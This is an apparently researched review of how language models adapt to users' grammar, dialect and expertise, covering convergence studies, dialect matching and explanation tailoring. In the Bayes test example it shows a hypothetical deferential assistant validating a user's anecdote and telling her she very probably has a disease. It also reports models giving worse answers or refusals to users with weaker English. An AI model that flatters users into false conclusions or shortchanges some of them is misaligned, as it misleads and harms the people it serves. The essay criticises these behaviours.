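The best way to control for topic is to have everyone discuss the same thing. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) created 17 versions of GPT-4o by instructing each to write in a different style. They had every pair discuss "What makes a day a good day?" and kept 124 of the 136 conversations, dropping the twelve that got stuck in loops.

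They then broke the sentences down into grammatical rules, such as building a noun phrase from an article, an adjective and a noun. For each rule that one speaker used in the second half of a conversation, they checked whether the other speaker had used it in the first half. They ran the same check against the first half of an unrelated conversation. For a rule of average frequency, the odds of finding it were about 22% higher in the same conversation than in the unrelated one. In 650 human telephone calls, the figure was about 26%. The callers discussed various topics, so topic may account for some of the 26%, which makes GPT-4o's 22% look quite strong.

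In a second experiment, Kandra and colleagues ran 520 conversations between one pair of these agents and found that their grammar grew steadily more alike. This is weaker evidence of adaptation, because both agents might have gradually stopped following their instructions and drifted back to GPT-4o's usual style. Such drift wouldn't explain the first result, since it would also make an agent's grammar more like that of unrelated conversations. Neither speaker was a person, though, and a model may adapt differently to a user who writes in fragments.

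*Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that real users and language models converge in grammar. The researchers measured complexity in four ways, including how deeply phrases are nested and how far apart related words are, and tested whether the gap between the two sides narrowed over a conversation. In 50 German dialogues in which one person explained a board game to another, the gap on one of these measures narrowed in 76% of cases, against 48% when the researchers shuffled the turns. In 7,850 English conversations with language models, it narrowed in 41%, against 47% after shuffling. The researchers also found no convergence between people in English dialogues about following a route on a map, and only weak signs of it in everyday conversation.

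Wang and colleagues found that users and models grew more alike on a score that compares all four measures at once. However, that score can count a user's simpler sentences as matching a reply whose related words are further apart, which is hard to see as adopting someone's manner. More importantly, their main test detects only a narrowing gap, so a model that adjusted fully in its first reply would fail it.

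### The first reply

GPT-4o seems to do much of its adjusting in its first reply. Chen and colleagues found that this reply was 0.171 more similar to its own user's message than to a random one. Over the next ten replies, the difference averaged 0.068 and showed no trend. Durandard and colleagues also found that language style matching (LSM) fell between the first and second exchanges and then stayed level.

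Blevins tested whether users and models followed each other's use of function words and nouns more or less closely as conversations went on, looking separately at each side, each word type and each of the eight languages. Only 10 of the 32 trends were statistically significant, and they went in both directions. For function words, both sides followed each other more closely over time in Russian and less closely in Portuguese.

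Chang and Wang's *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry* appears to disagree. It reports that users and models converge over time, though its evidence doesn't establish that matching rose. The study used conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In 98 word categories, the trend in matching differed significantly from the average, and in 58 of those it was above average. But if the average was falling, matching could have fallen in those 58 categories too.

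If priming works in models as it does in people, a model should match the user's style most closely when the user's share of the text is largest. This is usually at the start, when the input may contain only the user's message and the developer's instructions. After that, the model's own replies make up most of the conversation. In the GPT-4o sample, the median reply was 271 tokens long and the median user message was 18. The drop in similarity after the first reply is therefore roughly what priming predicts, but the first message also tends to set out the task, which would raise similarity by itself.

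The scripted dialogues offer some support for this explanation. Blevins and colleagues compared each model's first line with all the turns before it. On most measures, the line resembled its own character's earlier lines more than the other speaker's, and the human lines showed the same pattern. A model that has written several long replies in one style therefore tends strongly to continue in it. A user who dislikes an assistant's manner may do better to start a new conversation than to continue and hope the assistant adjusts.

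### Users adapt too

Users adapt to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other, at least by the directional score. They score 0.035 on function words, close to the 0.036 in DailyDialog and above the figures for the Ubuntu chats. If anything, their score is too low, because ChatGPT's long messages reduce it. Blevins suggests that once a machine writes fluently enough, people's unconscious habits of conversation work as usual. This fits Branigan's finding that people adopted a partner's terms most when they thought it was a basic, outdated computer, since ChatGPT gives them less reason to make that kind of effort.

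Chen and colleagues report that users also drift gradually towards GPT-4o's style. The drift came entirely from "I", "you" and related pronouns. Articles, prepositions and the other categories showed no reliable change, and there was no reliable drift in conversations about coding. Chen and colleagues think users may be changing how they present themselves, but the evidence for this is thin. Similarity rose in only 50.2% of the conversations, and the average increase was tiny. People also say "I" less as a telephone call goes on, and GPT-4o uses the word sparingly throughout, so the same habit would bring users closer to GPT-4o's style without any influence from the model.

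In the telephone calls, callers were less similar to their own partner than to a random stranger, by 0.031 on the same measure. One explanation is that people in a good conversation take different roles. While one tells a story, the other says "uh-huh" and "really?", so their function words differ. If so, low similarity doesn't always mean that a conversation is going badly.

Users also change how they write before the model has replied. *Stylistic Shifts in Human–LLM Conversations* found that people's messages to chatbots and to human representatives differ in politeness, grammatical fluency and variety of vocabulary. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of customer service chats in which first messages to a language model were 14.5% less polite and 5.3% less fluent than those to a person. The model's style can't have caused that, so people are presumably adjusting to what they think they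 are talking to.

People can adapt their strategy as well as their style. In *Human Alignment* (2025), people played a word game in which two partners try to arrive at the same word. Players changed how they communicated when their partner was a language model, whether or not they knew it was one.

It is unknown whether any of this lasts beyond the conversation. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 17.5% of computer science abstracts in early 2024 showed signs of editing by a language model. But people who let a model rewrite their abstracts may still talk and write as they always did.

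### Newer models

These results come from older models, none of them from 2026. The WildChat studies cover GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the other archive covers mostly models from 2023, and the scripted dialogues used Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

Within that range, newer or larger models didn't match their users noticeably better. GPT-4's average LSM was 0.682 and GPT-3.5's was 0.685. When Durandard and colleagues asked models to continue 571 extracts from novels, the larger models tended to match the extracts slightly less well than the smaller ones. Blevins and colleagues found a similar tendency in their dialogues, but it wasn't statistically significant.

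Instruction tuning made a larger difference than model size in the scripted dialogues, and developers change their post-training from one release to the next. A newer assistant might therefore match its users more or less than GPT-4 did, and its general ability doesn't reliably predict which. The repetition of users' nouns is more likely to persist, because any assistant has to reuse some of a user's words to answer the question.

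## How training decides whose speech is matched

Function words reveal little about dialect. Two people can use pronouns and prepositions at the same rates even though one writes "she keep asking" and the other "she keeps asking". Kou and colleagues, in *Answering in the User's Variety*, found that language style matching (LSM), which compares function-word use, moved by less than 0.04 when a request switched between standard English and a dialect. They therefore counted the spellings, words and grammatical forms that distinguish one variety of English from another, and repeated the count after each stage of training. Their results show when a model stops matching its users and whose speech the training favours.

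### Twin requests

The researchers wrote each of 287 requests in Standard American English and in six other varieties: British, Australian and Appalachian English, African American English (AAE), Nigerian Pidgin and Singlish. They also made an informal and a formal version in standard English. In one request, a user buying theatre tickets for "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies" asks, "Do y'all have any tips?" The Standard American English version uses "keeps" and "you" instead. The content is the same across versions, so a consistent difference between the replies must come from the variety.

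To score a text, they compared the places where it used a dialect form with the places where it could have:

Density = dialect forms used / (dialect forms used + standard forms used where a dialect form was possible)

The convergence ratio then compares the replies with the requests:

Convergence ratio = (density in replies to dialect requests − density in replies to their standard twins) / (density in dialect requests − density in their standard twins)

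Suppose the AAE requests use AAE forms in 40% of the possible places and their twins use none. If the replies to the AAE requests use them in 10% of places and the replies to the twins use none, the ratio is 10/40, or 0.25. A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they don't differ at all. A reply may offer few places for spelling, Singlish or Nigerian Pidgin forms, so the researchers counted those per 100 words instead. They also ignored quotations and any run of four words that a reply shared with the request, so repeating the user's phrases didn't raise a model's score.

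The dialect requests are somewhat artificial. Software produced them by applying grammatical rules and word lists, and nobody adjusted them to match how often real speakers use each form.

### What happens to the replies

Kou and colleagues studied ten families of open models whose developers had released a copy after every stage of post-training. One of these models, OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, reproduced British spelling at a ratio of 0.171 after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ratio to 0.120 and preference training lowered it to 0.058. After a final round of reinforcement learning, it was 0.060.

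OLMo-2-7B's convergence to informal writing fell further, from 0.413 to 0.039 after fine-tuning and 0.009 after preference training. However, the first figure depends heavily on formatting. A pretrained model only continues text, so the researchers had to present the request as part of a conversation. The model scored 0.413 when they used a chat model's formatting, but only 0.023 when they used a plain transcript. The fall during preference training is more reliable because the formatting was the same before and after. Preference training lowered convergence to informal writing in all ten model families and to British spelling in nine.

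Although preference training can teach a model to agree with its users, here it made models sound less like them, except when users wrote formally. After preference training, OLMo-2-7B still converged to formal requests at 0.141. A user who writes formally gets a somewhat more formal answer, while one who writes casually gets much the same answer as anyone else.

The pretrained model reproduced little dialect grammar even before fine-tuning. When it simply continued the user's text, it scored 0.022 for reproducing features of African American English (AAE), and after fine-tuning the score was close to zero. The low pretrained score seems to be evidence against a pure priming account, which predicts that a model will match whatever it has just read, but the artificial requests may be partly responsible for it. When the researchers used real AAE tweets paired with human translations into standard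 English, the pretrained model scored 0.150 with chat formatting. After preference training, it scored 0.009 on the same tweets.

The models can still write in dialect. When told to reply in AAE, OLMo-2-7B used AAE features at 57% of the rate found in authentic text, compared with about 1% without that instruction.

Commercial chatbots also match some varieties more than others. In October 2026 the researchers sent 100 of the requests, in every version, to Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None scored above 0.009 for AAE or 0.053 for informal writing. They scored between 0.089 and 0.207 for British spelling and between 0.116 and 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin. Users who write in Pidgin may therefore get a reply partly in Pidgin, but those who write in AAE will almost certainly get standard English.

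### What the training favours

If a model answers everyone in standard English, its training may have treated all varieties alike, or it may have discouraged some more than others. The replies alone can't show which, so Kou and colleagues looked at how each training stage changed the probability of replies the model might never give.

They started with two replies that have the same content. The matched reply uses the user's dialect ("your sister, who keep dragging you") and the standard reply doesn't. For any request and reply, the change that a training stage made is

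Change(request, reply) = [log P(reply | request) after the stage − log P(reply | request) before it] / number of tokens in the reply

The matching bonus combines four of these changes:

Matching bonus = [Change(dialect request, matched reply) − Change(dialect request, standard reply)] − [Change(standard request, matched reply) − Change(standard request, standard reply)]

The first pair of brackets measures how far training favoured the AAE reply over the standard English reply when the user wrote in AAE. The second measures the same thing when the user wrote in standard English. Subtracting the second accounts for the fact that training may have made AAE less likely for everyone. Suppose the stage raised the AAE reply by 0.01 and the standard reply by 0.05 for the AAE user, and by 0.01 and 0.03 for the other user. The bonus is −0.04 − (−0.02) = −0.02, which means that training moved the model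 away from AAE more when the user wrote in AAE than when the user wrote in standard English.

The actual figure for OLMo-2-7B and AAE was −0.018, and the bonus for AAE was negative in nine of the ten families. These figures are for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate scoring model. After the researchers adjusted for the length of each matched reply and how likely it already was, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish in all ten families. The average gap was 0.020, or about 2% in relative probability per token.

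The ten-out-of-ten result is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers added this test after registering their plan. Their planned test pointed the same way in nine families, but clearly in only two. In the largest OLMo-2 model, the gap was reversed before the adjustment. The comparison also sets spelling against varieties that differ in grammar and vocabulary, so the gap may not be due to prestige. But Singlish particles and British spellings are both matters of vocabulary, and they still got bonuses of opposite sign in seven families, which suggests that grammar isn't the whole explanation.

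The training data also contains no obvious penalty for dialect. Software that detects dialect features flagged only 0.81% of the prompts in OLMo-2-7B's preference data, and the preferred and rejected replies to the African American English (AAE) prompts contained almost equal amounts of AAE. The models probably generalised from the many preferences about standard English.

A hidden preference of this kind could start to matter when a model is set to adapt to each user. When OLMo-2-7B was told to match the user's style and register, its convergence to British spelling rose from 0.058 to 0.104, but its convergence to AAE rose only from 0.001 to 0.003. A "match my style" setting would do almost nothing for AAE speakers, though it would have some effect for users who write in British English.

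### Calibrated accommodation pairs

Kou and colleagues also tried to train a small model, OLMo-2-1B, to match its users' dialect. They added preference pairs in which the user writes in dialect and a dialect reply is preferred to a standard one. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 such pairs to 120,000 ordinary ones had little effect. With 60,000 added pairs, a third of the total, the model began to match its users, even on dialect features that those pairs had left out.

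But the model matched users' dialect poorly. Its Singlish replies used the trained features at 1.07 to 9.47 times the user's own rate, depending on the training run, while its AAE replies used them at less than half the user's rate. It also began using dialect in replies to people who had written in standard English. The training pairs rewarded dialect without indicating how much to use or when to stop.

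Calibrated accommodation pairs are meant to teach a model how closely to match a user's speech. Half of them penalise matching too little, a quarter penalise matching too much, and a quarter penalise imposing a dialect on a user who didn't use it.

| Fault penalised | User writes in | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching too little | Dialect | Dialect, near the user's density | Standard English |
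| Matching too much | Dialect | Dialect, near the user's density | Dialect features throughout |
| Imposing dialect | Standard English | Standard English | Dialect features throughout |

The fairest comparison is with one-sided pairs produced by the same software. Both versions made up a third of the training data, and the gains below are relative to a model trained on the same number of standard-English pairs.

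| | Calibrated pairs | One-sided pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in convergence ratio, on features not trained | 0.173 | 0.201 |
| Singlish features in replies, relative to the user's rate | 0.79 times | 10.41 times |
| Dialect features added per 100 words for standard-English users | 0.001 | 0.378 |

The calibrated pairs produced a similar gain without the caricature, and the model followed other instructions as well as before. Each type of pair was necessary. When the researchers replaced the pairs that penalise excessive matching, convergence rose by 0.583, but the model kept using dialect even when asked for standard English. When they dropped the pairs that protect standard-English users, the gain almost disappeared. Perhaps training must include both kinds of user for the model to learn that the right reply depends on who is writing. Fine-tuning on well-matched replies without contrasting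 examples had no effect.

The method still failed three of the five criteria the researchers had set in advance. AAE replies used AAE features at only 0.17 times the user's rate. The dialect in replies barely became denser when the user's did. A user who wrote "Please answer in Standard English" still got some dialect. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the gain was only 0.017, just short of the required 0.02. Developers can use calibrated pairs to teach a model restraint along with matching, but the resulting model is some way from reliably following its user.

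### Whether to answer in dialect at all

Even a model that could match every dialect perfectly might be wrong to do it. One argument for matching is fairness. Chatbots already give British users some British spelling, and Singaporeans seem to have just as strong a claim to their own variety. *DialectLLM* (2026), which presents a system for generating dialogue in several Englishes, calls dialect-appropriate replies essential to meeting the needs of people who don't speak standard American English. Another argument is ease of use. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) describe earlier interviews and surveys in which speakers of African American English (AAE) had to change how they talked before a machine would understand them, which they found frustrating and alienating. An assistant that always answers in the standard variety might also give users the impression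 that they should write that way.

The case against matching a user's speech starts with evidence that models have done it badly. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on messages from native speakers of ten varieties of English. Both models replied mostly in standard English. Native speakers rated replies to the eight less prestigious varieties 19% worse for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension than replies to standard American and British English. When the models were asked to imitate the user's style, their replies showed poorer comprehension and more stereotyping.

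Some of this has changed. Sandoval and colleagues had three later models, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral, continue interviews and tweets in AAE. They asked 228 Black Americans to judge the results alongside the original speakers' words. On average, the judges found the models' AAE about as authentic as the human text and mostly disagreed that it was mocking, though they slightly agreed for Llama's tweets. These results are only loosely comparable with those from 2024 because the models were given several examples of real AAE. Without examples, they often refused or went off topic.

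The averages also hide some bad cases. One judge gave the highest possible mockery rating to a Mixtral continuation full of spellings such as "wuz" and "dat". The judges also perceived clearly more AAE features in GPT-4o mini's versions of the interviews than in the speakers' own words. This is over-accommodation in the ordinary sense, and respelling is an especially risky form of it because "wuz" sounds the same as "was" and only marks the speaker as someone who talks differently.

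Models also associate dialects with negative traits. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models the same statements in AAE and standard English and asked for adjectives describing the speaker. The models chose more negative adjectives for the AAE versions. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found similar associations in every model they tested, and these associations also affected the models' decisions about people. Calling someone a dialect speaker produced more bias than showing the model a sentence in dialect. This is a good reason not to store "speaks Bavarian" in a user profile, even with good intentions.

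### What speakers say

In the largest of the user studies, speakers of African American English (AAE) preferred an assistant that didn't use it. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (*Not Like Us, Hunty*, 2025) showed 498 AAE speakers two short videos and asked hard questions about them, such as the colour of a woman's watch. One assistant offered suggestions in AAE and another in standard English, and participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves. They relied slightly more on the standard English assistant, trusted it more and found it less frustrating. These differences were small, at about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but the difference in outright preference was larger, at 0.44.

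Participants' comments were divided. One said the AAE assistant's answers "felt more like me talking". Another said it "sounds like a joke and not natural", and some objected to AAE from software that a Black person might not have written. Others called AAE improper English, a judgement that linguists reject but many AAE speakers have heard all their lives.

The same study included 487 people who use queer slang, and they reacted differently, so it would be a mistake to generalise from one group to another. They had no overall preference. The slang-using assistant gave them a stronger sense that somebody was there, but it also frustrated them more. One wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Another wrote that "even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly".

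The task probably also counted against dialect. Participants were answering factual questions and the assistants used ready-made phrases, so a shared way of talking couldn't develop. The survey by Sandoval and colleagues suggests that the setting matters. They asked 104 Black Americans how an AI system should write in seven situations. People tended to want standard English for formal tasks and were more open to AAE in casual ones. In most situations they favoured either standard English throughout or a switch they controlled. Automatic detection was more acceptable for completing text messages, where matching the user's dialect seems less presumptuous because the system is writing on their behalf.

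Voice may matter too. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had AAE-speaking students rate written and spoken chatbots that used varying amounts of AAE. The written chatbot that used standard English scored best on every quality, and the one with the heaviest dialect did worst. Raters noticed that most of the models sounded like young men, although the prompts specified a middle-aged woman. In the spoken chatbots, students liked an African American voice, and the best version combined that voice with standard wording. The panels had only 12 and 8 people, so these findings are tentative but worth following up.

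Bilingual speakers seem more willing to have a machine mix languages with them. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), people generally enjoyed doing a map task with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English, as long as it did so predictably. When it mixed them at random or produced phrases that no bilingual would say, such as "la fork", they enjoyed the task less and did worse at it.

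These studies support standard English as the default for written replies to AAE speakers, with dialect available to anyone who asks for it. They don't support the automatic matching that the calibrated pairs are designed to produce. People's preferences may change as they get used to better systems, and Finch and colleagues suggest that long experience of technology that uses only standard English has shaped what users expect.

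### Understanding is a separate matter

An assistant can understand a dialect perfectly without ever writing in it. People who disagree about whether it should reply in dialect can therefore still agree that a question in dialect deserves as good an answer as the same question in standard English.

Speakers themselves distinguish between an assistant that understands their dialect and one that answers in it. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages. Of these, 71% thought a voice assistant that understood their dialect would be useful, but only 48% thought so of one that answered in it. For chatbots, the figures were 52% and 34%. Several respondents worried that a machine would get their dialect wrong. The respondents were volunteers, and more than a third were active in preserving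 their dialect, so the survey probably overstates the demand for dialect replies.

Poor understanding also distorts the evidence about what users want. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which multilingual users avoided languages that they didn't expect a conversational agent to handle. In the paper's own experiment, 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people speak Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole, chatted with a bot about university life and then about local food and culture. The students wrote mostly in English both times, but the share of messages in Spanish or the creole rose from 15% on the first topic to 24% on the second. They reported being as comfortable switching languages with the bot as with a person. Somebody who writes to an assistant in standard English may prefer it, or may have learned that nothing else works, and the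 assistant can't tell which from the message.

A developer can test for the more basic failure, giving worse answers to users who write in dialect, by sending the same question in dialect and in standard English and comparing the answers for accuracy and completeness instead of style. If a user asking about their sister's theatre tickets gets worse advice when they write "y'all", the assistant has failed them, whichever variety it replies in.

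## Fitting explanations and reasoning to the user

An assistant can adapt its reasoning to a user in three ways. It can change the explanation it shows, such as by replacing a formula with an example. It can change the method it uses to work out the answer. Or it can change what counts as good evidence, such as by giving a friend's story more weight than a study because the user finds stories convincing. A user who asks an assistant to "explain it my way" might get any of these, but only the first is nearly always safe.

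### One test result, three users

Suppose a disease affects 1% of people. A test for it comes back positive for 90% of people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and 9% of those who don't. Three people without symptoms have tested positive, and each asks an assistant how likely they are to have the disease.

The first is an engineer who wants the formula. Bayes' rule gives the probability of illness once the result is known:

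P(ill | positive) = P(positive | ill) × P(ill) / P(positive)

The bottom line has to include everyone who tests positive, ill or healthy:

P(positive) = 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99 = 0.0981

P(ill | positive) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.09

The second user says that formulas make her eyes glaze over. The assistant could tell her, "Out of 1,000 people, ten have the disease, and nine of those ten test positive. The other 990 are healthy, but about 89 of them test positive too. That makes 98 people with positive results, and only nine of those people are ill, so your chance is about 9%. I'd recommend a follow-up test, because 9% is a lot higher than 1%."

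The third user writes: "My friend tested positive last year and she really did have it, so I know this test is right. I've got it, haven't I?" A deferential assistant might answer, "I'm so sorry. Your friend's experience shows how reliable the test is, so you very probably have it too." This answer is kind and suits someone who reasons from stories, but it is badly wrong. The friend was one of the nine people whose positive result was correct. Another 89 had false alarms, which people are less likely to tell stories about.

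The assistant can still use the friend to explain the right answer: "Your friend was one of the unlucky ones. For every person like her, about ten others get the same result and turn out to be healthy." This reply uses the third user's way of reasoning without accepting one case as proof.

If the friend's result had been a false alarm, a deferential assistant would have said "you're probably fine", which is true but only by luck. Checking only the final answer would not reveal the fault in its reasoning. If the person with the disease had been the user's sister, and the disease ran in families, the story would have been real evidence. The starting figure might be 5% instead of 1%, and the same formula would give about 34%.

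### What can safely change

An assistant can vary its explanation freely as long as every version is true and supports the same answer with the same confidence. Bayes' rule and the example of 1,000 people meet this condition because they are the same calculation in two notations.

An assistant can adapt its reasoning method to the user only if the method is reliable for the problem. Counting cases in an imaginary group of 1,000 people would fail for a disease that affects one person in 100,000, because the expected number of cases would be only 0.01. Choosing a cruder method for beginners would sometimes give them worse answers. The assistant can instead work out the answer with the most reliable method and explain it with another.

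The standard of evidence shouldn't depend on the user, though it can depend on the decision. A friend's word is enough for choosing a film but not for choosing surgery, whether the user is an engineer or someone who hates formulas. The assistant can also explain what follows from a premise it rejects. For example, it can say what an astrologer would make of a birth date without treating astrology as evidence.

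### Prior knowledge and learning styles

The best evidence for tailoring explanations concerns what people already know. Kalyuga explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* that strong support helps beginners but can stop helping, or even do harm, as they learn more. Beginners have little room in working memory for new material, so a worked example spares them effort. Someone who knows the subject has to read the same example and reconcile it with what they know.

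Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article for teachers, describes a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 studies by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod. Students with little prior knowledge learned more with high support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with a lot learned more with low support, by 0.428. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few of the studies covered primary schools. The studies looked at lessons, however, and a user can skip a paragraph of an assistant's reply more easily than a student can skip part of a lesson.

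The learning-styles hypothesis sounds similar but has much weaker support. It holds that people learn best when teaching matches their preferred medium, so "visual" learners should get pictures and "auditory" learners should get speech. In 2008 Pashler and colleagues wrote that to test this, researchers would have to sort learners by style, assign them at random to different kinds of teaching and give them all the same test. Each group would have to learn more from its own kind of teaching, because otherwise one kind might simply be better for everybody. Pashler and colleagues found too little evidence of this sort to support matching.

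Later reviews have given the idea little support. *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis* found no overall improvement in learning from matching. A review of 17 meta-analyses, summarised in Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025), put the effect at 0.04 standard deviations. *Is it really a neuromyth?* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2024) gives the most favourable estimate. It combined 21 studies of 1,712 people and found an average benefit of 0.31 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.57), but only 26% of the learning measures showed the crossover, and only five of the studies met the quality standards.

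The average gain from matching can be misleading unless each group does best with a different treatment. If visual learners gained 0.6 from pictures and auditory learners gained nothing from speech, the average benefit of matching would be 0.3, but a teacher could show everyone pictures and lose nothing. Prior knowledge meets this condition, since beginners and experts benefit from opposite treatments.

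An assistant therefore has good reason to find out what a user knows about a subject and little reason to record that she is a "visual learner". It can still draw her diagrams if she likes them. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger note that combining words with pictures helps students generally, especially those with less background knowledge. They also warn that people who are told they have a learning style may stop practising other ways of learning, and a stored label could encourage this.

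### Systems that adapt to a user's level

Writing for a given level is the easier half of the problem. *Cognitive-Level Adaptive Generation via Capability-Aware Retrieval and Style Adaptation* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) describes the Cognitive-Level Alignment Framework (CLAF), which is given the user's level and writes a basic, intermediate or advanced answer. It looks up concepts in a graph that assigns each one a level, and keeps only those at or below the user's. A model trained by direct preference optimisation then writes the answer in a matching style, while a third component steers its wording towards the chosen concepts. The dataset contained 593 questions, each with three answers.

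A second model judged whether the answers fitted the intended level. A small Llama model's answers did so 89% of the time with CLAF, but only 49% of the time with just examples in its prompt. With just examples, it mostly wrote at an intermediate level, so 93% of its intermediate answers fitted, but only 26% of its basic ones and 29% of its advanced ones did. GPT-4o without CLAF scored 83% with no examples and 89% with them, matching the small model's score with CLAF. Three schoolchildren and three graduate students also preferred CLAF's answers to GPT-4o's, but six people are too few to settle much.

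None of these scores directly measures whether the answers are right, and CLAF's filter could remove something essential. If the graph marked false positives as an advanced concept, a beginner with a positive test would not see the one fact that explains why 9% is so low.

COMPASS, a system from Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, explains plans for teams of robots and people on building sites and farms. It also receives the user's profile, which is AI expert, domain expert or non-expert, and then chooses the tone, format and amount of detail. Because it can't observe how attentive a user is or how much they understand, it assigns probabilities to the possibilities and picks the settings that users are most likely to accept. It estimates acceptance from past reactions:

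Estimated acceptance = (accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2)

In a demonstration with invented feedback, AI experts had accepted 29 explanations in paragraph form and rejected 8, giving an estimated acceptance rate of 0.77. After further feedback brought the totals to 34 and 57, the estimate fell to 0.38 and COMPASS switched to a step-by-step list. This is a sensible way to choose a format, but it would be dangerous to choose conclusions this way, because users can reject an explanation for being unwelcome.

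In a study with 32 participants, people didn't always like the explanations they had asked for. Each person rated an explanation, stated their preferences and received a version rewritten to match. For the building site, the 15 AI experts raised 21 of their ratings for detail, tone and format and lowered 10. The 13 non-experts raised 16 and lowered 13. The four domain experts raised 3 and lowered 7, though nearly all of them said the new version helped them understand the plan. Participants also understood the word "detailed" differently. Of the 19 experts whose first explanation was supposed to be highly detailed, 12 called it a summary.

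### Guessing the level

*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) does try to work out what the user knows. Forty students used a chatbot to research topics in chemistry, computer science and business. Before each of 1,270 queries, they rated their own expertise on a five-step scale from novice to expert. A language model guessed each rating from the query, a record of how it was typed, including pauses and deletions, and ten of the same person's other queries with their ratings. It was instructed to start from the person's usual level and normally move at most one step.

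| Basis for the guess | Average error, in steps |
|---|---|
| Wording, typing and ten rated queries | 0.40 |
| Wording and ten rated queries | 0.49 |
| Typing and ten rated queries | 0.79 |
| "Novice" every time | 0.95 |
| Best of the earlier methods tested | 1.16 |

The fourth row follows from the ratings, about half of which were "novice". Always guessing "novice" would have beaten every earlier method in the comparison, so ExPerT's 66% improvement on the best of them is less impressive than it sounds. Its guesses are still good, but they rely heavily on the user having already rated ten queries, and ExPerT did worse with examples from other people. Monitoring someone's typing is also intrusive, and it improved the guess by less than a tenth of a step. Park and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment can also affect typing.

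Users preferred the adapted replies. Average satisfaction rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5 when the chatbot used the students' own ratings of their expertise. In a follow-up with 16 of the students and a newer model, asking students their level worked about as well as guessing it. Replies scored 3.59 without any information about expertise, 3.98 with the guessed level and 4.01 with the student's own rating. Students who rated themselves higher also tended to do better on a quiz after each task. Self-described novices averaged 5 to 6 out of 9, and the most expert group averaged more than 7.

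However, users can be satisfied with an explanation without learning much from it. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) found in an experiment with 85 people that users of a standard assistant felt they understood the material well but learned the least. An assistant that gave guided hints produced the largest gains. An explanation matched to the user's level might be so easy to read that the user never notices what they haven't understood.

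### When the guess is wrong

One computer science student, who self-rated as an expert, typed "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling and multilevel queue scheduling". The model classified the student as a "novice" from the wording alone, because a request for everything resembled a request for an overview. It also overestimated a chemistry beginner, who typed a question about spectroscopy so fluently that the model chose "proficient" when given only the typing record.

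An assistant can also fail to adapt to differences it has evidence for. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* tested two models on conversations with users whose command of their second language was limited, adequate for work, or native. The models chose almost the same mix of languages for all three levels.

According to the meta-analysis, withholding support hurts beginners slightly more than unnecessary support hurts experts, and The eLearning Coach's *novice versus expert design strategies* highlights the same asymmetry. An assistant that can't tell whether a user is a beginner or an expert should therefore explain a little too much. It can also reduce the harm from either mistake by giving the answer first, defining technical terms in a few words, and leaving the longer explanation until the end, where an expert can ignore it.

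A stored expertise level goes out of date quickly. The students in the ExPerT study changed their ratings from one subtopic to the next, raising them as they learned and lowering them when they met unfamiliar material. The analyst with the checkout test may know statistics thoroughly and nothing about medicine. An assistant that relied on a profile calling her an "expert" would give her the wrong explanation of a positive medical test.

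### Worse answers for some users

A simpler answer can be as good as a technical one, but some users may get worse answers. In 2024 Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara tested three leading models on factual questions and found that inaccurate answers and refusals disproportionately affected users with weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States.

A newer and much larger test covers fluency but not education. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests for writing help from Chinese speakers and had a model translate each into English at several levels of skill. They sent 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models and had another model score the replies out of five. Each request had scores from one to four for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). Replies scored 0.04 to 0.14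 points higher for each one-point rise on one of these scales. For comparison, replies from a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher.

Part of this gap may arise because requests that score low for content are vague or undeveloped, and nobody could answer them as well as full ones. Mechanics is better evidence of unequal treatment, because a misspelt request usually contains the same information as a correct one. Mechanics also had one of the larger effects. The scores are approximate, because the judging model agreed only moderately with human raters.

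The replies rarely copied users' spelling mistakes, but they tended to reproduce their weak organisation and limited vocabulary. This kind of matching is least helpful for writing tasks. Someone who asks an assistant to draft a letter because their English is poor doesn't want it to read like their own writing.

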